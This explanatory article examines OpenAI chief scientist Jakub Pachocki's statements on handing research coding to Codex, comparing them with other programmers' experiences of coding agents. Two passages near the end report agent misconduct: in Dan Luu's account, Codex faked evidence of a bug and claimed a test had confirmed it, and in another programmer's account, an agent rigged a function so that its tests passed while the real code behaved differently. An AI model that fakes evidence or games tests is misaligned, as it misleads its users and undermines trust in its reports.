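# Jakub Pachocki's account of AI taking over his research coding

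## Who Pachocki is and what coding for AI research involves

Jakub Pachocki (born 1991) is a Polish computer scientist and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. In March 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that AI models now ran experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, though, as The Decoder reported, he would not let them design the whole thing. In 2012 he won Google Code Jam, an international programming contest, and competed for the University of Warsaw team that came second in the world finals of the main university competition. He then earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI in 2017. According to OpenAI (2024), he led the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. He also led Strawberry, the internal project behind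 OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left.

Pachocki's coding habits deserve some attention because he is an expert programmer who resisted AI tools. In a programming contest, people write programs against the clock, and an automatic judge runs each one on hidden tests. Winners have less to gain than most people from help with typing, and as late as early 2025 Pachocki still typed his code himself, without even autocomplete. Weak programming skill therefore cannot explain why he changed his mind. His medals are only a partial credential, though, because contest programs are short and self-contained, while research code at a company like OpenAI is part of a very large body of other people's code.

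He is also an interested party. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app*, the company includes Codex in its paid ChatGPT subscriptions and sells extra credits to heavy users. Fortune (2026), citing company figures, reported 1.6 million weekly users about two weeks before the interview came out, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million by June. Pachocki also had a more personal stake, because he had set out two targets in October 2025 on an OpenAI livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). The first was an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. The second was a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned on the same broadcast that the company might be "totally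 wrong" about the dates. OpenAI has since announced that it met the first target.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. This is some evidence that he is candid and not only trying to sell OpenAI's tools. It is weaker evidence that he doesn't overrate Codex, because the sales pitch and the warning both depend on the tools working well.

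### One small experiment, from idea to result

Research coding means writing the programs that set up, run and measure an AI experiment, rather than writing software for customers. In a typical case, a researcher training a small language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, might suspect that it would learn more from the same text if the learning rate fell more slowly. The learning rate sets how much training changes the model's internal numbers at each step, and it usually starts high and falls. Testing the idea involves writing code, waiting for machines and using judgement, in proportions that vary a great deal between experiments.

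Before anyone writes code, the researcher has to judge whether the question is worth asking, what to compare the new schedule with, and how small a model they can test and still get a result that holds for a large one.

To change the training code, the researcher types a second version of the function that sets the learning rate, and adds a switch so that the same program can train a model either way. For this idea, that might take twenty lines. An idea that changes how a model is spread across hundreds of chips could take thousands.

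The evaluation, the code that measures how good each trained model is, is mostly typing too, but someone has to choose the measure. A common one for small language models is bits per byte on text that the model never saw in training. If the text is N bytes long and the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of it, the score is

bits per byte = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

Lower scores are better. Blind guessing among the 256 possible bytes would score 8, and a score of 1 means the model's predictions leave one bit of uncertainty per byte on average. Dividing by the number of bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

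Launching the runs takes a command or two, and then the researcher waits. Identical code gives slightly different scores from run to run because each run starts from random numbers, so a single run of each version would be weak evidence of which is better. Three runs of each version, at five minutes a run, take half an hour on one machine, while larger models can take days or weeks. The researcher may also have to monitor the runs during that time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, counts monitoring as work in its own right, in which people watch runs in progress, catch problems and get failing runs working properly again.

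Then something breaks. If the program crashes with an error message that points to a line, the researcher only has to type a fix and wait again. Other failures produce no message. Suppose the researcher forgot to connect the switch, so all six runs used the old schedule. Every run finishes with a reasonable score, and the obvious but false conclusion is that the new schedule makes no difference. Finding that kind of bug takes judgement, because somebody has to distrust a result that looks fine.

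Reading the results also takes judgment. Suppose the old schedule scores 1.008, 1.010 and 1.012, and the new one scores 1.005, 1.007 and 1.009. The average improves by 0.003, but runs of the same version differ by as much as 0.004. The researcher could pay for more runs, try a bigger model, or drop the idea, and these scores aren't enough to determine which is best.

Judgement of this sort can matter far more than the amount of code. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an example involving Pachocki in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*. When work on the Dota system began, everyone assumed that existing algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would not keep improving with more computing power, so the plan was to invent new ones. Pachocki and a colleague asked whether anyone had tested that, and nobody really had. They took a standard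 algorithm and doubled the number of processor cores week after week, and the system kept getting better. Asking the question required no code, though the work that followed required plenty, since by Brockman's account most of the apparent limits turned out to be bugs.

Judgement here covers both research design and software design. Research design means deciding which question to study, which experiments would answer it and when to stop. Software design means deciding what the parts of a program are, what each does and how they fit together. A person or a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

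Epoch AI groups the tasks in AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to classify what OpenAI's researchers use agents for. Building is mostly typing, running is mostly waiting, and deciding, designing and analyzing are mostly judgement, though every phase includes a little of the other kinds of work. Analyzing results, for example, involves typing the code that draws the graphs. Communicating findings doesn't fit well into any of the three categories.

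The share of an experiment's work that goes into writing code depends heavily on the experiment's size. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that coding time tends to be the main cost of small experiments, and that people remove most bugs at small scale before a large run. A tool that only writes code therefore helps most with small experiments like the one above.

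### Four ways of writing the code

Pachocki used Vim, a text editor that programmers operate entirely from the keyboard. In plain Vim, the programmer writes each line, runs the code, reads any errors and goes back to fix them.

Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. When GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, VentureBeat described it as a service that suggests whole lines of code inside the editor. The programmer has to be there for every line, accepting or ignoring each suggestion. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT can write a whole function or file on request, but the person still copies the code into place, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat.

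A coding agent does away with the copying and pasting. It consists of a language model and ordinary software that opens files and runs commands at the model's request. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains the mechanism in Bolin (2026), *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Suppose the researcher types an instruction to add the slower learning-rate schedule and check that a short run works. The software puts the instruction into a prompt, together with a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run some command. If the tool call is to open the training file, the software opens it, adds the contents to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The next reply may contain an edit, and the one after that a command to start the short run. If the run crashes, the software adds the error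 message to the prompt and the model generates another edit. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message instead of a tool call.

A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. If every step adds about the same amount of text, n steps send roughly n²/2 times that amount in total. Codex avoids most of the extra computing by reusing earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The prompt must still fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. When a session gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

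The loop is good at correcting mistakes that show up in a command's output. The unconnected switch would not show up unless somebody had written a test for it. A programmer's blog post from October 2025, *Experiences with GPT-5-Codex*, reports the same problem with software in general, saying that the agent goes badly wrong without enough tests to debug against. The programmer reviewed each plan in detail before allowing any changes, and often asked for one step at a time. Corrections and new instructions that a person gives before the task is finished are called interventions, and the number an agent needs is one measure of how much work the person has actually handed over.

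On 7 March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch, a program that shows how much of a small experiment people can hand over to an AI agent. According to *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist*, a person writes a research charter in plain language. The agent then edits one training file, trains a model for five minutes, checks the score in bits per byte, keeps or discards the change, and starts again, about twelve times an hour. The agent does all of the coding and makes some of the decisions, such as what to try next. Karpathy kept the other decisions for people by fixing the data, the measure and the time limit in advance.

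### When Codex came out

MIT Technology Review's article dates the release of Codex to January 2026, but OpenAI's own pages give earlier dates. The dates are confusing partly because OpenAI has used the name twice. OpenAI (2021) announced the original Codex on 10 August 2021. It was a language model descended from GPT-3 that turned plain English into code and supplied the suggestions in GitHub Copilot. OpenAI retired the original Codex models in March 2023.

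The agent dates from 16 April 2025, when OpenAI launched Codex CLI, an open-source program that runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A second version, which works on remote servers, followed on 16 May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), tasks typically took one to thirty minutes. The company's technical teams were already using the agent, most often for repetitive jobs such as renaming things and writing tests. Users could not yet correct it while it worked.

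Codex improved quickly. On 15 September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, a new model that had worked alone for more than seven hours on large tasks in the company's testing. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) reported that nearly all of the company's engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July.

The release closest to January 2026 is the Codex desktop app, which Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, reported on 2 February. The app lets a person manage several agents at once. The agent already existed, and the programmer Simon Willison, who had a few days of early access, described the app in Willison (2026), *Introducing the Codex app*, as an interface over what Codex CLI could already do. A stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, also came out in February.

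Codex had been available for eleven months by the time of the interview, and many of Pachocki's colleagues had adopted it by the previous autumn. He therefore did not drop a long-standing habit within about two months of the tool's appearance, as a January 2026 launch would imply. He compares his current practice with that of a year earlier, just before Codex CLI launched. OpenAI had not yet released a Codex agent, and the tool he described refusing was autocomplete. He may also have had access to 10X, an in-house forerunner of Codex that Latent Space mentions.

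## What Pachocki said about his own coding, before, during and after March 2026

Pachocki described his new way of working in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, published by MIT Technology Review on 20 March 2026. The article, by Will Douglas Heaven, is mainly about OpenAI's plan to automate research and covers Pachocki's own coding only briefly. Some of the wording in that part is Pachocki's and some is Heaven's, and the two are easy to confuse.

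### The claims in the interview

A year before the interview, Pachocki did not use autocomplete. He preferred to type everything himself in Vim, and he called himself "very pedantic about my code". There is little reason to doubt this description, since he knows his own habits and had described much the same ones in public six months earlier. A programmer who is pedantic about structure and style presumably takes more persuading than most to let a machine write code.

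The latest models persuaded him. By March he could have a model run experiments over a weekend that would have taken him about a week to code. "That's hard to argue with," he said. The Decoder retold this as experiments that "used to eat up a full week of coding", which implies that Pachocki had been spending whole weeks coding experiments like these, whereas "would have" leaves open the possibility that he would never have got round to them.

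Pachocki did not think the model was at a level where he would let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". Heaven introduced this as a refusal to hand over "complex design tasks", which is Heaven's phrase. The Decoder's headline went a little further and had Pachocki saying that AI is not at the level to design complex systems. His statement is narrower, since it concerns leaving the model in charge of an entire design. A programmer could hold that view and still ask Codex for design suggestions.

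It is also unclear what "the whole thing" refers to. It might be a program or a series of experiments, so he could have been talking about software design or research design. He may well have meant both.

Pachocki, whose company sells the tools, conceded that some people may not find them useful yet. He also said that nobody at OpenAI edits code all the time any more. That would be true even if every engineer there still edited code for half of each day, and he knows his colleagues' habits less well than his own.

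In the same article, Pachocki described the automated research intern, then due in September, as a system for delegating tasks that would take a person a few days. An experiment that takes a week to code is longer than that, so if Codex could do such experiments in March, task length cannot have been the only difference between it and the intern. Heaven also quoted an outside researcher, Doug Downey, who praised the coding tools but asked whether their success would carry over to wider areas of science. Pachocki had no doubt about the direction. He expected people to keep setting the goals, but foresaw "a whole research lab in a data center".

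### A weekend against a week

The week and the weekend in Pachocki's comparison cover different work. The weekend includes the agent's coding, its corrections and the running of the experiment. The week covers only Pachocki's coding, and he would still have had to run the experiment afterwards. The ratio of seven days to two, which would make the agent 3.5 times as fast, is therefore not a like-for-like comparison.

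Let C be the time Pachocki needs to write the code, c the time the agent needs, and R the running time, which is the same for both. The speed-up in calendar time is then

(C + R) / (c + R)

Pachocki put C at about seven days and c + R at no more than two. He did not give R. If the runs take almost no time, the speed-up is 7/2, or 3.5. If they take nearly the whole weekend, it is 9/2, or 4.5. Both figures assume that the agent was busy until Sunday night. It may have finished sooner, since someone who starts a job on Friday evening and checks it on Monday morning has no particular reason to care when it finished. If the agent took eighteen hours, including six to run the experiment, it would have been nearly ten times as fast as Pachocki.

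His own time savings are harder to work out, because he did not say how long he spends instructing the agent and checking its work. Suppose a week of coding takes 40 hours at the keyboard, and reading the results takes another 6 hours whoever wrote the code. If he spends 4 hours instructing the agent and checking its work, his total falls from 46 hours to 10, a ratio of 4.6. If he checks the agent's code as pedantically as he used to write his own, those 4 hours could easily become 20, which would bring his total to 26 hours and the ratio down to 1.8.

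The forty hours are doubtful too. Pachocki helps run a large research organization, and with that many meetings, a week of coding might mean only fifteen hours of actual coding. Twenty hours of checking the agent's work would then take longer than writing the code himself.

The number of ideas Pachocki tests might not change. One experiment a week and one experiment every weekend both come to 52 a year. He would have his weekdays free, but he would learn nothing more about language models unless he used that time for other experiments. He could instead start several agents at once. If each experiment took ten hours of his time, he could test four ideas in a forty-hour week, as long as OpenAI gave him enough computers to run them all.

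These sums hold only if Pachocki would have done the experiments anyway, and he may not have. A chief scientist with one free week will spend it on the idea he finds most promising. When testing an idea takes only a few instructions on a Friday afternoon, he will try less promising ones as well. Some will matter, but he hasn't saved a week on each, because he would have skipped them without the agent.

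An experiment's results are only valid if its code is correct. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), the investment firm a16z's conversation with Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, one of the two guests said that silly bugs can go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment, and that finding one can be a real breakthrough for a research programme. People wrote such bugs long before agents did, so the problem is not specific to Codex. But a run that has finished by Monday morning may still be wrong, and Pachocki did not say how often the agent's experiments were correct.

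The remark therefore doesn't imply a single speed-up figure. Under reasonable assumptions, it is consistent with a tenfold gain in calendar time, a modest gain in working hours and no gain in ideas tested.

### What one person's account can establish

Pachocki can reliably report that he no longer types all his code, and that he now lets a model do a kind of work he used to keep to himself. One reliable case is also enough to show that models can do something, such as write and run a correct experiment that would have taken an expert a week to code.

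The limit Pachocki described is also more credible than his praise. His commercial interest in Codex gives him a motive to exaggerate how well it works, but much less reason to invent a weakness. A small admission can make a sales pitch more convincing, but "I wouldn't let it design the whole thing" would be an odd one to choose, because his company plans to automate its own researchers.

The time saved is uncertain because the week is only Pachocki's estimate of how long the job would have taken him. He did not code the same experiment both by hand and with Codex to compare the times. Programmers are known for underestimating their own tasks, so the real saving could be larger than he thought. It could also be smaller, because a person who has just got used to a fast tool may remember the old way as slower than it was.

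He also chose the examples, and people tend to tell interviewers about the weekends that went well. He didn't say how often he came back on Monday to unusable work. If that happened often, handing over the coding may not have saved him time. Suppose only one weekend in three produced a usable experiment, and he tried again only at weekends. He would wait sixteen days for a result on average, about twice as long as if he had coded it himself. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the true success rate is one in three or nearly every time.

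Session logs could settle much of this. Codex works through a series of tool calls, so a log would show when the agent started, when it finished and how many interventions it needed. Pachocki offered no logs and did not name the model, which may not have been available to the public. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, from The Transcript Desk, he describes how a colleague at OpenAI tried a model on research problems by hand while it was still in training. OpenAI staff can evidently use models before anyone else, so a sceptic who repeated Pachocki's experiment with the public version of Codex might be testing a weaker model.

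Finally, Pachocki is an unusual user. He can spot a bad line of code faster than most people, he can use the computers of a leading AI company, and he works with the people who build Codex. These advantages should help him get more out of an agent than an ordinary researcher would. But as a contest winner, he also had less to gain. It is impossible to tell from his case alone which effect is bigger.

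### September 2025

Pachocki had already told much of the story in his March interview six months earlier, in a conversation a16z posted on 25 September 2025. One of the interviewers congratulated the guests on GPT-5-Codex, which had come out that day, so the recording dates from 15 September. The published transcript puts the guests' answers under Chen's name, but the person who talks about Vim is almost certainly Pachocki, because he told Heaven the same thing in March and Chen seems to take over only after that passage.

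The interviewer had asked how much the two of them still coded, and how much of OpenAI's code AI now wrote. Pachocki gave no figure for either. He said he had always been "extremely reluctant to use any sort of tools" and "just used Vim pretty much". The latest coding tools, and GPT-5 in particular, had convinced him that this was "no longer the way". OpenAI had released GPT-5 only the month before, so the change he described was probably a few weeks old.

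His example was refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. He said the model could refactor thirty files almost perfectly in about fifteen minutes, so "you kind of have to use it". Refactoring suits an agent because the program already works, so the agent can run the existing tests after each change and see at once whether it has broken anything. Much of the remaining work is tedious, and people tend to make mistakes when they repeat it across many files.

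An experiment is harder to delegate because some of the code is new and nobody knows in advance what result it should give. If the two examples are typical of what Pachocki was delegating, he trusted the model with noticeably more in March than in September. They may not be typical, though, since he may have picked the refactor just because it was fresh in his mind.

He had already described a limit in September, though more vaguely. He said coding with the model felt like an "uncanny valley", the term for the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. The model excelled at so many things that he had to use it, but it was "not quite as good as a coworker". He did not say then what a coworker could do that the model could not, but he gave at least a partial answer in March, in his remark about design.

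Pachocki may have used models for mathematics before he used them for coding. Earlier in the conversation, one of the guests, probably Pachocki, said that an older reasoning model, o3, was the first to be useful to him every day, especially for working through a formula or a derivation. The speaker found it "fairly trustworthy" for that. If the speaker was Pachocki, this fits with what he said the following spring about how much easier mathematics is to check.

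### April 2026

Pachocki gave his fullest account in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), a podcast released on 9 April. The host asked about Karpathy's autoresearch, so they must have recorded it after 7 March, at most a few weeks from Heaven's interview and perhaps before it. It is best read as a longer statement of the same view, and any difference in tone is poor evidence that the models had improved between the two.

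Pachocki said OpenAI had reached the point where it used Codex for "the majority of actual coding". This goes beyond the claim that nobody edits code all the time, but he did not specify what he was counting. A majority of lines would be easy to reach, since an agent can produce thousands in an afternoon, while a majority of the changes that engineers keep would be more impressive. The word "actual" suggests that he did not mean a majority of all the work, including deciding what to write and checking it afterwards.

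The host asked how OpenAI would know that it had built a research intern. Pachocki's answer largely solves the puzzle in the March article. He said an intern differs from a full automated researcher in how long it can work mostly on its own and how specific its task has to be. He did not expect a system that year that could carry out an instruction like "solve alignment" (make AI systems reliably do what people intend). But for more specific tasks, such as carrying out a researcher's particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, he thought OpenAI had "the pieces that we mostly just need to put together".

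How much of the research an agent does depends on how specific its task is. In a small language-model experiment, an intern could handle "Make the learning rate fall more slowly, train three models each way and compare the scores", while "Find a way for the model to learn more from the same text" is a task for a researcher. Both might take a week and end in the same twenty lines of code. But with the specific instruction, a person has already done most of the research design by choosing the question, the comparison and the number of runs.

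The host also asked whether a person would need a software engineer's skills to supervise agents that run for days. Pachocki replied that people already need little experience for many outputs, but that anyone building "something bigger" would probably still want to supervise. Somebody has to have the whole in view, he said, and recognize "what building blocks fit in and which don't". The agent can make the blocks, but a person still has to do the software design. This is a clearer statement of the limit than the one in March.

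He expected the limit to ease over the following months, with people gradually giving models vaguer descriptions and less supervision. He said models that could work alone for a couple of days were "not very far" off. In the September conversation, the OpenAI guests had said their models could reason for one to five hours. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the earlier one came up in connection with competition problems, but Pachocki plainly thought the length of time models could work was growing fast.

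Pachocki never directly explained why a model that can write a week's worth of code would be worse at fitting the pieces together, but one of his remarks helps explain it. In the version from The Transcript Desk, he said it is much easier to tell whether a model has made progress in mathematics than in coding. Programming contests are an exception, because a judge can score them. In most programming, the abstractions have to be right and the code has to handle all the edge cases.

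An abstraction is a way of dividing a program so that each part can ignore the details of the others. A bad one can pass every test on the day the agent writes it. Suppose the agent adds the new learning-rate schedule by copying the whole training file and changing a few lines. The experiment runs and the scores are correct. Six months later there are forty copies of the file, and somebody who finds a bug in the original has to fix it in all of them. The agent had nothing to correct because no command printed an error message, but a programmer as pedantic as Pachocki would have objected to the copying on the first day.

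In the April interview, Pachocki made another comparison with a week, this time about mathematics. He said he had seen a model come up with ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two. The model was working on First Proof, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians had chosen to represent their daily work, and one problem came from the field of his own doctorate. This remark is about mathematical ideas and the March remark is about code, so they do not confirm each other.

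He evidently thought the models were capable of some original thought. He said OpenAI had got some minor but useful research ideas from GPT-5.2 Pro, though he called this very small compared with what he expected. (The Transcript Desk's edited version has GPT-4.5 Pro here, probably by mistake.) But someone still has to decide whether a good idea is worth a large experiment, and a model that occasionally produces one is still far from being able to plan a month of work.

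### September 2026 and after

Five months later, on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models could now collaborate with people and each other and "carry out research projects". Based on OpenAI's internal results, he also expected that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors.

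This may be a smaller change than it sounds from refusing to let the model take charge, because carrying out a project is different from designing it. Pachocki did not say who had chosen the questions or planned the experiments. He wrote nothing about his own coding and neither repeated nor withdrew the limit, so his last known words on the subject date from spring 2026 and describe the models of that time. By September he was writing about GPT-6 Astra, and he did not say whether he would trust it with a whole design.

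On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had met the target for a research intern. It said the intern can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, but a person has to define them clearly. Fortune reported that a system able to set its own research questions remained a target for March 2028. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, people at OpenAI still oversaw research priorities, the evaluation of results, and decisions about whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

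According to OpenAI's official account, then, the limit on research design was still roughly where Pachocki had put it. But we can't tell from these statements whether Pachocki, or anyone else at OpenAI, now lets an agent plan a large program from start to finish. An agent could do that while still working under human direction on a well-defined task, so the limit on software design could have disappeared over the summer without contradicting anything the company announced.

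Pachocki wrote in the essay that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than abilities that are hard to quantify. In April he said that good code is harder to recognize than a correct proof. Together, these remarks suggest that models should learn to write working code sooner than they learn to structure it well, though Pachocki did not draw this conclusion himself. Even if models improve more slowly at design, they could still improve enough to overturn a judgement made six months earlier.

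In March, Pachocki wanted people involved because the model was not good enough, but in his September essay his reason was safety. He argued that the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people in the process and the future in human hands. He also called for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had agreed on shared safety standards.

This makes it harder to tell from OpenAI's behaviour what its models can do. In March 2026, when Pachocki kept a design for himself, it was a sign that he thought Codex would do it badly. If people at OpenAI still approve every large design in 2027, it might be because they think the models would do it badly or because the company has decided that people should approve them.

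## How other programmers and researchers describe the same change

Many experienced programmers changed how they work at around the same time as Pachocki, and several have described the change in more detail than he did. Most of them aren't selling a coding agent. Their accounts can't show how much time he saved, but they help show whether his experience was unusual and whether other people also kept doing the design themselves.

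### Andrej Karpathy's change of mind

Karpathy is the closest comparison. Like Pachocki, he is a leading AI researcher who was slow to trust agents but later used them for experiments on language models. He had less to gain than Pachocki from praising them. In March 2026 he was working independently and running an education company, Eureka Labs, according to Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). However, his 1.9 million followers on X gave him some incentive to make striking claims.

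In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train and run a small imitation of ChatGPT. He had tried Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the project and found them "net unhelpful" (quoted in Willison 2026). The agents were good at boilerplate, the standard code that appears across the internet, but nanochat was arranged differently and they kept treating it as if it were standard. A month earlier, Pachocki had said that GPT-5 had converted him to using AI for coding. The two men probably disagreed because Pachocki's example was reorganizing code that already worked, while Karpathy was writing something new.

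Karpathy dropped his low opinion of coding agents within weeks. In November he did about 80 percent of his coding by hand and 20 percent with agents, and in December the proportions were reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. By February he was saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His October remark that agents "just don't work", which The Decoder contrasts with his later view, was about agents that could replace an employee or an intern. He thought those would take about a decade.

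Karpathy also gave an example much like Pachocki's weekend. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that an agent took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard, which Karpathy said would have taken him a whole weekend three months before. If a weekend means sixteen hours of work, the agent was about thirty times as fast. That is well above what Pachocki's remark suggests, but a dashboard is fairly standard code and needs no training runs. Like Pachocki, Karpathy was estimating how long the job would have taken him and hadn't done it by hand to check.

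Still, The Decoder reports that he compared the models to "sloppy junior developers" who make subtle conceptual mistakes, act on wrong assumptions without asking, and overcomplicate things.

### What autoresearch did

In Autoresearch, which he released in March, Karpathy lets the agent change anything in the file that holds the model and its training procedure, about 630 lines of code, but doesn't let it change the code that prepares the data and computes the score.

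Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy autoresearch explained* describes an agent that reads all of the training code before it edits anything. If a five-minute run improves the score, the agent uses the edited file as its new starting point. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

Karpathy left an agent running like this for about two days on a small version of nanochat. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then applied all of them to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. Karpathy later gave the same 1.8 hours as the starting point of a second round.

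The test on the larger model matters because a loop like this keeps some useless changes by luck. Scores vary at random between runs, and a change only has to beat the best score so far. Suppose that none of the 700 changes had any effect. The first would still beat the original score half the time, the second would beat both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of changes kept would be

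1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

A few of the agent's 20 could therefore have been flukes on the small model, but a gain on a different model is much less likely to be luck.

An 11 percent gain in two days is good, but people had not run out of improvements to find. Karpathy put the training time at 3.04 hours at the end of January, and it fell by a third in the next five weeks or so, before the agent started.

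### Research or automatic tuning?

Some critics said Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to search automatically for better models. Karpathy replied that the older methods for searching over model designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

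In another exchange he conceded part of the point, saying that without more specific instructions the agent tended to do something like hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting settings such as the learning rate. He had even considered calling the project "autotune". Another critic argued that a standard statistical search would have found most of the changes much faster. That may well be right for the first round, but somebody has to list the settings for such a search in advance.

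The second round is a better example of research coding. Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another open-source project, modded-nanogpt, and it came back with changes to the model's structure as well as more tuning. Some of them helped, and the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. A search over a fixed list of settings could not have produced that code. An engineer at Nvidia made a similar case for the method from experience, saying that each idea for fixing a particular kind of network meant editing core code, sometimes including the way training was spread across several chips. Still, Karpathy had chosen the question, the measure and where the agent should look for ideas.

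Asked about autoresearch in April, Pachocki said it was in the spirit of what OpenAI was building. Karpathy went further, expecting every leading AI company to run swarms of such agents, with people "(optionally)" contributing at the edges. He admitted that those companies' training code is vastly larger than autoresearch's 630 lines, but called the rest "just engineering". Pachocki's doubts were about that engineering, because he said somebody has to see which building blocks fit into something bigger. The agent in autoresearch doesn't face that problem, since it can read the entire program before each change, so autoresearch is weak evidence against his view.

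The two men agree more closely about measurement. Karpathy said that agents could work on improving any measure that can be evaluated efficiently enough, but he didn't expect the same progress where success is harder to score. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

### Code that nobody has read

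People who use agents heavily disagree most about whether they need to read the code. Simon Willison, who builds open-source tools for programming and working with data, has moved a long way towards not reading it. He sells sponsorship on his blog, so he gains from a large audience, though not obviously from praising any one company's model. In April, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026), he estimated that he had not typed about 95 percent of the code he produced.

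He said the bottleneck had moved to testing, by which he mainly meant finding out whether an idea is any good. He now often built three prototypes of a feature because each took so little time, but he had no confident way to tell which was best. He could run four agents on four problems at once, but doing so left him "wiped out for the day" by 11 in the morning. Pachocki could in principle run several experiments at once, but he too might run out of attention before the day ended.

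A month later Willison admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even in software that other people rely on. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026), he compares this to using another team's software at a large company, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. He is uneasy about this, because each time the agent succeeds, he is tempted to trust it at the wrong moment. His example of code he trusts is routine web code that runs a database query and returns the results. Research code is riskier to leave unread, because an experiment can run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

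In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu explains with some amusement that he went on to use agents far more heavily even after one faked evidence of a bug. In 2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced the bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and told him a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake it.

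Luu is comfortable releasing code that no person has reviewed, as long as it is tested heavily enough. He spent a decade at a company that designed processors, where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company didn't review code by default, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. But he says models write poor tests by default, and that good ones depend heavily on direction from the user. So he lets models write the code but still does much of the work of deciding how to check it. He may also have something to gain, since he asks in his post to meet people who buy training tasks for AI models.

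Another programmer, who had no product to sell, tried Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on personal projects in 2026 and was much less satisfied. The agents were consistently useful for finding bugs, refactoring and writing small scripts. Letting them write serious code was not a gain overall, because they made bad decisions that the programmer could not catch in review, and serious problems kept turning up long after the changes were accepted. In one case, the programmer had changed a function and told the agent to update the function's tests. The agent instead added a switch to the function, so that the tests all passed by checking the old behaviour while the real program used the new one. This is the kind of failure one would expect from Pachocki's remarks about design.

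The three programmers handle unread code very differently, but they were also writing different kinds of code. Willison trusts agents with routine jobs, Luu has unusual expertise in testing, and the third programmer's worst failure was a board game whose rules took longer to check than to program. A new AI experiment is often more like the board game than like a routine job.

### Research accounts from later in 2026

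Ben Stolovitz is a research engineer at Salesforce AI Research, which is not one of the companies building the most powerful models. In *How I use AI (Oct 2026)* (Stolovitz, 2026), he says he supports scientists, builds quick prototypes, and uses about $3,000 worth of AI a month. He lists coding among his main uses and says everything is very different from a year earlier. He is also drafting a personal policy on when to use AI, partly because he has seen researchers "delegate their thinking to machines". Pachocki said in March that the model wasn't ready to take charge, while Stolovitz seems more worried that people will let AI take charge anyway.

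Emmy Liu, who was finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, started using agents late. In August, she wrote in *When We Did Research By Hand* (Liu, 2026) that she regretted dismissing the hype too easily. Like Pachocki, she is a researcher who resisted at first, but her income doesn't depend on Codex.

### Who writes these accounts

The dates in these accounts are consistent. Karpathy puts the change in December 2025. Luu has used AI fairly heavily since November 2025, and Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, traces the change to models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month. Those releases fall between Pachocki's September and March interviews, so they could explain why his example grew from refactoring thirty files to running whole experiments.

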